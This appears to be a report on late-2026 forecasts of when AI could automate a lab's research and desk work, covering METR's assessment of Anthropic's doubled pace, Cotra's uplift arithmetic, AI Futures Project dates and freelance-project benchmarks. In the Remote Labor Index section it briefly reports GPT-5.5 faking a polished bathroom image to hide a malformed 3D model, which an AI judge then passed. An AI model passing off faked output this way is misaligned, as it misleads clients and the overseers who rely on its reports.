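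When they put their rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's other estimates, the chance that better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation because it assumes AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at working on them.

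### Choosing what to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart.

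Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most models did little better than chance, including Opus 5.0, whose estimated efficiency on TasteVal was higher than the best experts'. Each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, but the contrast suggests that a model can be good at running experiments on a given problem without having a researcher's sense of which problem to take on.

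However, nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so agreement with the researchers doesn't show that a model was right. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 77% comes from unusually easy cases. A model that disagreed with them on the other cases might have had the better judgment.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse at matching its concrete approaches. This comparison gives an AI no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued.

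Anthropic got a more favorable result when it compared the next steps that AI proposed in real research sessions with those of the human researchers, according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. Anthropic rated the AI's step better 50% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. These steps were all part of research already under way, which is also where AI does best on TasteVal.

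If choosing projects is AI's main remaining weakness, a lab would need far fewer researchers than it employs today. Running experiments occupies many people, but a handful could choose projects for thousands of AI agents. The lab's leaders would still depend on that handful, but hardly at all on the hundreds of others whose cooperation they need now.

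## Why did forecasters move the automated researcher to 2027?

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) sooner than any of his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, but gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published an update in which every author thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown in development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would exist before 2028. The biggest of many influences on their forecasts was a report METR had released five days earlier on how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

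### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most public evidence about AI's effect on a lab's research comes from the lab itself, but Anthropic let outside researchers from METR study its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

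METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that some disagreed.

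Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it. Publishing everything might therefore reduce the disagreement but not end it.

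### What the index measures

The main evidence that METR could publish is a graph of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. The index avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks and models on one scale. It uses item response theory, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, which is a technique that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its standard form,

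expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. If one model took an old test and a new one, it connects the models that took only the old test with those that took only the new one.

Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to another reference page, *Epoch AI*.

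凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's baseline starts a month before that, so it already includes this speedup, and the new acceleration comes on top of it. The earlier speedup also shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace when AI is doing very little of the research, so a doubling is not enough to show that AI has taken over researchers' work.

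METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't clearly confirm the acceleration. A steady rise on the index goes with a constant doubling time for time horizons, so doubling the pace should halve the doubling time. METR estimated the doubling time at just under three months in January 2026, which should have fallen to about six weeks by November, but its November estimate was 3.6 months. The two results can both be right, because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates and the horizon trend covers the best models from every lab over a longer period.

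The estimate of 1.9 also depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. One such choice is how to estimate each benchmark's difficulty, which matters most for the newest models. Only the hardest benchmarks can distinguish those models, and few models have done well enough on those benchmarks to establish how difficult they are.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are misleading. METR's report does not establish which explanation is right.

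The benchmarks are also an uncertain guide because most of their tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, and better data on the same benchmarks would not fix this. Epoch AI, which measured the acceleration of 2024, cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Much of the work that a lab's researchers still do themselves is hard to check, such as choosing which problem to work on. Naam found that the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI was growing far more slowly than benchmark trends implied. Models could therefore improve twice as fast on the index while improving more slowly at the work labs still need researchers to do.

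### One jump or a steeper trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the models before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that it might have happened because Anthropic trained an unusually large model. If so, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. A single jump in the middle of a short series can look like a lasting shift to faster progress, particularly when most of the later data points come from the same family of models.

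In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that someone looking only at public models could make a case for this. He argued that the internal models in METR's graph rule it out, because they kept climbing at the faster rate after Mythos Preview. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure from one of Anthropic's model reports, to 1.9.

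In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph from METR's report in several ways to see how well other explanations fit. dprkay found that one version matched the data quite well. It has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, it is 1.69 times as steep. In this version, the jump explains some of the acceleration, but most of it remains.

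The same exercise also showed Anthropic's smaller Opus models gaining almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models, which they would soon overtake if both trends continued. dprkay suspected that the smaller models were catching up by learning from the larger ones' output, which would be a temporary gain. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace, though the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern might be noise.

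The evidence for *some* acceleration is fairly strong, since it holds up under each of these changes to the analysis. A factor of 1.5 to 1.7 seems about as defensible as 2. The difference matters because a small change in the pace implies a large change in how much AI must be helping, as Cotra's calculation below shows.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR's "guess", which it called substantially uncertain, was that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in progress as of October 2026. It thought other factors probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI became the main reason only later.

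METR was confident that one obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, does not explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 noted that Anthropic redacted the specific evidence for this from the public version. Some employees METR interviewed favored other explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the fact that it did not involve AI.

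Tadepalli raised a different objection: if AI lets researchers test many more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them on. That compute is for experiments, so it would not show up as larger training runs. If AI multiplies research labor by some factor and Anthropic raises its research compute by the same factor, then with Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speedup. Fifty-five percent of METR's 80% is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below one half.

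Part of this dispute is about how to divide credit for the speedup between AI and chips. If Anthropic bought the chips because it had AI to use them, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole speedup. But the distinction matters for forecasting when AI could replace researchers, because the more of the speedup came from chips, the less AI must have contributed.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

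A lab's researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two for its models to improve twice as fast. Cotra calculated the required speedup in three steps, each of which relies on a disputable assumption.

She began with the two sources of effective compute, which are larger training runs and better software. Let s be the share of the old pace that came from software, and suppose training compute keeps growing as it did before. If software then improves m times as fast, the overall pace, relative to the old one, is

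s × m + (1 − s)

For this to equal 2, m must be 1 + 1/s. Software must now improve three times as fast if it supplied half of the old progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra considered 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then used 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

Her second step is about experiments. She assumed that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives

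m = L^0.5 × C^0.5

where L and C are labor and experiment compute relative to their old trends. If C has stayed on trend, L must be m². A range of 2 to 3 for software therefore becomes 4 to 9 for labor.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Labs used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute each year. When progress speeds up, they use up the easy ideas sooner, but their staff grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year's worth of old-pace software progress makes the next year's worth take 50% more labor. Six months at triple speed would then bring an extra year's worth of progress, raising the labor needed from 9 times the old trend to 13.5 times. Cotra's own estimate after this step was about 10 times, and she thought substantially more or less was plausible.

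A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than ten times the staff would, because ten people working together get much less than ten times as much done as one. Cotra compared the uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside their building. She doubted that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Each assumption makes a large difference. The table leaves out the third step and changes one thing at a time in the first two.

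| Assumption | Software pace needed | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace doubles because of AI, software supplied half of progress, labor and compute matter equally | 3 | 9 |
| Software supplied two thirds of progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labor has Greenblatt's exponent, 0.55 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Labor has an exponent of one third | 3 | 27 |
| Experiment compute also triples relative to its trend | 3 | 3 |
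| Overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase | 2.4 | 6 |
| Overall pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Tadepalli's point about research compute has one of the biggest effects. If Anthropic tripled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, labor would only have to triple too. An exponent of one third has the opposite effect. Experiments then matter more than labor, so getting the same result takes an enormous amount of extra labor.

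Cotra found support for her figure of 10 in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. Her first two steps turn an uplift of 12 into an overall pace 2.2 times the old one, close to METR's figure. However, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR had criticized this kind of self-report earlier in the year.

Kwa (2026) estimated the same kind of speedup from Anthropic's output of code and got a lower number. Its central estimate was that coding agents alone multiplied what researchers get done by about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Applying Cotra's first two steps to that figure gives an overall pace of about 1.3 times the old one, which is at the bottom of the range METR considered unsurprising and near the 1.4 it got from all developers' models. Kwa's estimate covers an earlier period and leaves out any help that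 AI gave with thinking and choosing experiments, so the true figure for October should be higher, but it would have to be four times as high to match Cotra's.

If an uplift of 10 also held for coding, the AI Futures Project's formula from August would put the automated coder about five months away. With Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 and his doubling time of five months, the date would be April 2027, or May 2028 if the uplift were 2.5.

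### How the AI Futures Project got its dates

Lifland and colleagues used METR's two estimates to calculate how much AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They stressed that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, for the reasons Cotra gives. By this estimate, reality was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that had made the group well known.

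The size of the speedup also surprised forecasters. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The group then estimated the date of a SAR in six ways, none of which takes into account a deliberate slowdown.

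| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimates | February 2027 (median), or later with an added condition |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much work Claude leads | Late 2027 |
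| Staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the group's own model. The forecasters left its structure and their earlier uncertainty about each input unchanged, ran it many times, and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the remaining runs showed slower growth between May and November.

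This procedure treats METR's estimate as exact. METR's own range starts at 1.3, and a forecaster who had considered 1.7 very unlikely should respond to an uncertain measurement of 1.7 by believing the true value is a little lower. The surprise could also be a reason to distrust the model and give its old prediction little weight. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with the model, but reached no strong conclusion in what they called a highly preliminary analysis. If the model is wrong in some unknown way, the February date is also suspect, since it comes from the same model.

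The research-taste method is simpler and shows most clearly why a faster pace brings the SAR closer. On Kokotajlo's August estimates, going from a median researcher's taste to a top researcher's takes about 16 points on the index. That is 13 months at 15 points a year and less than seven at 29. If AI had a median researcher's taste in September 2026, as it typically did in the filtered simulations, it would reach a top researcher's in about April 2027 at the faster pace. The method's published dates are a few months later because it usually starts from a lower level of taste. Those dates could be too late because the method assumes that automation won't speed up progress further, or too early because it assumes that taste in a lab's own research rises in step with a benchmark index.

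For the third method, the group noticed that each extra point on the index seems to increase uplift by more than the point before, and extended that trend. If staff reports of uplift are accurate, a SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help twelve months ago, the SAR arrives in July. The second assumption gives the earlier date because it means all of today's uplift appeared within a year, which makes the curve steeper. Doubting that AI was useful in 2025 therefore shortens the forecast, unless one also doubts the uplift of 2026.

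Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software alone, without more chips. From this, the forecasters inferred that a SAR would come in 2027. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, and only moderately toward the runaway progress that might follow. He thought a doubled pace refutes the view that a shortage of compute would stop extra labor from helping much, but it doesn't show that compute won't become the limit later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

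Davidson also pointed out that if AI did not cause the recent acceleration, and progress sped up without much extra labor, then each unit of research effort must be producing more than it used to, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up a new set of easy improvements. Once AI supplies a lot of labor, that labor will also produce more. So doubts about AI's role weaken the case that researchers are about to become unnecessary, but they are less of a reason to think progress could not be fast afterwards.

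### Extending Anthropic's record of what Claude leads

The fifth method comes closest to measuring whether AI can replace staff, because it estimates how much of their work AI leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. The AI Futures Project extended Anthropic's graph of these estimates and projected a SAR in late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used a similar method and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

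Because the history is so short, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026 and 95% in March 2027. The published extrapolations fall between the two. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the first tasks Claude took over were the easiest.

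Even 100% on this measure would not amount to a SAR, because a person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads. Claude ran none of the work autonomously in August, so the graph contains almost no history of autonomous work, which is what forecasters most want to extrapolate. If supervision turns out to be a formality, the step from leading a task to running it alone will be short. But if supervisors regularly catch mistakes that would have ruined an experiment, Anthropic would still need its researchers even if Claude led every task.

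The last method extrapolates the staff's self-reported uplift along an exponential curve. The forecasters thought this curve might underestimate future uplift, which would partly offset any exaggeration in the staff's reports.

The six dates agree closely, but less evidence supports them than that agreement suggests. The first three use METR's estimate or the faster rise on the index, and the last two use Anthropic's assessments of itself. None of the methods uses a measurement of how much another lab's progress has sped up. They also start from what researchers achieve with AI. In the earlier notation, METR's evidence concerns how P(H, A) has grown, while a SAR depends on P(0, A), which nobody has observed. To get from one to the other, each method assumes that whatever has been improving will keep improving until people are no longer needed.

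The group's August forecasts already included that assumption, so it doesn't explain why the dates moved. The pace and the starting point changed, and METR had far better access to information on both than any earlier outsider. Forecasters seem right to have moved their dates much earlier. But a median of 2027 requires taking METR's central estimates more or less at face value and assuming that AI's weaknesses in open-ended research disappear about as fast as its weaknesses on benchmarks.

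The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent. It warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's speed test requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI plausibly causing much of the increase. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

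METR had read a private version of the same August report, and Brinsa describes that version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

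In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the test. After reading METR's public report, Cotra concluded that the company had already met it. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had neither taken part in the assessment nor seen the unredacted report.

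The remaining disagreement is narrow. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the twofold threshold, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side. The condition about AI's role seems easier to satisfy, since AI only has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and METR's guess was 80%. Cotra reads the policy as counting the pace Anthropic expects as well as the pace it has observed, so a company that expects to be progressing twice as fast very soon has more or less met the test already.

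In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's previous risk report overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated research. By November, METR believed that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while people were still supervising the work.

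## When could AI do a lab's other desk work?

A lab whose AI did all the research would still have other work to do. People at the lab rent data centers, negotiate with chip suppliers, license data, defend the network against intruders, keep projects on schedule and sell models to customers, which funds the next models. Anthropic now spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and its staff have to arrange those purchases.

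Part of this work would disappear along with the researchers. Recruiters, payroll staff and most managers serve other employees, so a lab with fewer people needs fewer of them. A lab could run for months on the chips it already rents without anyone buying more, whereas a break-in or a cluster that won't restart could stop research within days. Most of these staff have less leverage over a lab's leaders than the researchers do, because accountants and project managers are easier to hire than people who have trained a frontier model.

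The coding and research milestones don't cover a lab's other desk work. The drop-in remote worker, an agent that takes over an employee's whole job, would cover it one job at a time. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best people at nearly all cognitive work, would cover all of it, but that is more than a lab needs because it includes skills such as designing buildings.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a drop-in worker

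In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that drop-in AI workers would arrive if a few trends continued. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year. Together, the two trends multiply effective compute by about 10 each year, or 10,000 over four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

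More effective compute might only produce a cleverer chatbot, so he added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which meant removing the handicaps that kept the models of 2024 from using the intelligence they had. Those models began each task knowing nothing about the company they worked for. They answered almost at once, without the long stretches of thought and correction that a hard project takes, and they couldn't operate the software on an employee's computer. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of thought, about what a person thinks in a few minutes, and that a model able to use millions could do months of work.

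AI models can now do most of the longer thinking that the essays described. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, three months after the essays appeared, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish some tasks that take a person a working week.

Progress on using a computer has been patchier. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes agents that operate a desktop with more than 30 professional programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. The Center thinks computer use is still among agents' weakest skills. A writer at Epoch AI who tried AI on parts of his own job asked a browser agent to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform and Epoch's website. It moved some of the text to the newsletter but messed up the footnotes. He gave a 10% chance that an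 agent could do the whole task, very slowly, by the end of 2026, and 50% by mid-2028.

Aschenbrenner's remaining condition, that an agent can settle into a company and learn how it works, is harder to assess because most tests end after one task.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of remote work outside software. It uses 240 projects that clients might pay a freelancer to do, collected mostly from professionals on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished result. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours.

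In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring, with the center stone changed to a different cut. Another project is an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voiceover, and a third is a floor plan drawn from a scanned document, photographs and measurements.

Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's. The result counts as a success only if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

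| Published | Model or agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 13 months, the best agent went from one success for every 39 failures to about seven successes for every ten failures. Its odds of success doubled every 2.7 months on average. If that rate continued, an agent would complete 90% of the projects around September 2027 and 99% in mid-2028.

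That extrapolation is crude because testers got better at using the models while the models themselves improved. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized its work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median cost of $200 with a human. The last projects may also be unusually hard. In July, AI still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

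The same results are a reason not to use METR's time horizons to predict when AI could do office work. A time horizon makes sense only if AI fails more often at tasks that take people longer, but AI's success rate was about the same or slightly higher on the longer projects. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's trend to convert the length of a lawyer's or buyer's typical task into a date.

A lab without people would also need AI to check the work. A company can profit from an agent that succeeds 41% of the time if someone reliably rejects the other 59%. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched that of the human evaluators, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom when the actual 3D model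 was malformed. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, which is the kind of work that agents do poorly.

### From a project to a job

A freelance project is much simpler to hand over than a job. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed, and they excluded work that required dealing with other people or waiting to see the result. An agent in this test never has to ask what the client meant, take over from a colleague, find out partway through that the goal has changed, or answer for the work months later. Someone who buys chips for a lab does all of these things, often within one contract.

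In another respect, the test may be harder than a lab's desk work, because it includes a lot of design, video and audio, which a lab has little use for. Mazeika and colleagues noted that models already did relatively well at software, research and writing. Contracts, accounts and project plans consist mostly of text and numbers. AI may therefore be better at the content of a lab's office work than the 41.3% suggests, but worse at working under the conditions in which people do it.

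In a second test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI needed done. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch is a small research organization, so its work is probably closer to a lab's than ring design is.

The two results for Fable 5.2 are compatible. An agent that produces acceptable work on four projects in ten would be a useful contractor for a client who can reject the rest, but few employers would keep an employee with that record. Epoch's standard is more relevant to a lab that wants to replace its office staff.

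### Will research or office work come first?

If AI can take over research long before it can take over ordinary office work, a lab's leaders could stop depending on researchers while still needing a few hundred other people. If AI becomes able to do both kinds of work at about the same time, the leaders could stop depending on both groups at about the same time. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely.

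The argument that AI will automate research first is that labs will train it for that work. They know the work, own the records of it and want the result more than any customer does. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a lab could tune a model on its own code and concentrate reinforcement learning on AI research tasks. He also expected labs to automate their research as soon as they could, while other companies might take a while to give AI the knowledge it needs for their jobs.

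By March 2026, Redwood Research had published Greenblatt's view that AI's judgment doesn't currently transfer well between fields. He thought that in fields where labs do little reinforcement learning, judgment improves mainly through pre-training, which was advancing perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. On this view, a lab could have an AI that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at negotiating. Greenblatt's median estimate was that TED-AI would come about 1.75 years after AI R&D parity, assuming that parity came before 2035.

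Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do remote work in general. *Situational Awareness Summarized* explains that his automated researchers were drop-in remote workers assigned to AI research, the most consequential job. He is often counted on this side anyway, because he thought automating AI research alone could enormously speed up AI progress.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the opposing case in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research takes more than reasoning, because researchers also operate complicated software, coordinate with other people and keep long projects on course. AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, and many routine jobs demand less of these skills. They therefore expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary work, in disruptive waves that everyone would notice, before it fully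 took over research.

For evidence, they reviewed 14 tasks that the US government's occupational database lists for medical scientists. They judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, including only one of the five most important. They also had an AI model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that needed only reasoning, those that needed complex computer use and those that needed physical presence.

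They also thought a lab would earn more by training its models for ordinary office work than by building a specialized AI scientist, because the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for research and development.

The medical scientists' work is a poor guide to work at an AI lab, because several of their most important tasks involve toxic materials or tissue samples, whereas almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. Epoch AI itself noted this when it proposed a more detailed list of AI research tasks. The rest of the argument applies better, because running a large training project takes months of coordination, and an AI that could manage that would have much of what it needs to manage a procurement project.

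The results of 2026 partly support both sides. On TasteVal, where every task has a clear score, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of the human experts who tried. Weeks later, two stronger models fell short of Epoch's standard for an ordinary employee. Together, these results are roughly what Greenblatt's view predicts, at least for the parts of research that a program can score.

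AI did not automate ordinary jobs first in the way that Erdil and Barnett described. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting, but that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This may be partly because businesses are slow to use what AI can already do. The obstacles Anthropic lists include legal limits, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result. A lab can remove some of these from its own research much faster than a hospital or a bank can remove them from its work.

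But AI has not become much better at research than at other desk work either. The best agent's score on freelance projects, including jewelry and cartoons unrelated to training models, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. If labs were producing AI that was good only at research, scores like these should have lagged much further behind. As of September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still put the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Since AI had not fully taken over either kind of work, the evidence from 2026 could not show which it would take over first.

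The evidence seems to favor a short gap, with AI able to do a lab's research slightly before its other desk work. For a lab's own desk work, the gap could be shorter than Greenblatt's 1.75 years, because TED-AI covers thousands of jobs that no lab has. A lab can also train a model on years of its own contracts, support tickets and accounts, just as it can on records of its research. Automated researchers might shorten the gap further by finding ways for AI to learn a new job from less data, though Erdil and Barnett would expect a shortage of compute to slow them.

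AI will probably take over some desk jobs later than others because mistakes in them take longer to show up. In Greenblatt's experience, AI does far better when it can check its own work than when only its trainers can. An agent that reconciles invoices can see at once whether the totals match. An agent that signs a five-year lease on a data center may not learn for a year or two that it agreed to bad terms, and a lab signs too few such leases to learn much from them. A lab could therefore hand its bookkeeping to AI well before it could safely replace the people who negotiate for its chips.

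## Do the published dates agree, and how have earlier ones held up?

Forecasters broadly agree on the earliest date by which AI might be able to run a lab's research, but not on the latest. In November 2026, everyone who wrote the AI Futures Project's latest update thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

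Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a podcast conversation in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil estimated the chance that AI improving itself would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil, who had argued in 2025 that AI would automate much ordinary work before it fully took over research, gave about 20%. Both thought the difference was not huge.

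An asterisk in the table marks a forecast that predates METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic's pace of progress. The ranges for the automated coder (AC) run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Conditions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | October 2025* | September 2026 | Company target, which OpenAI says it met |
| Adequacy at AI research | Cotra | April 2026* | Within a couple of years | Thought it might already have happened |
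| AC | Kokotajlo | August 2026* | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| AC | Halstead | August 2026* | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | Same |
| AC | Lifland | August 2026* | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | Same |
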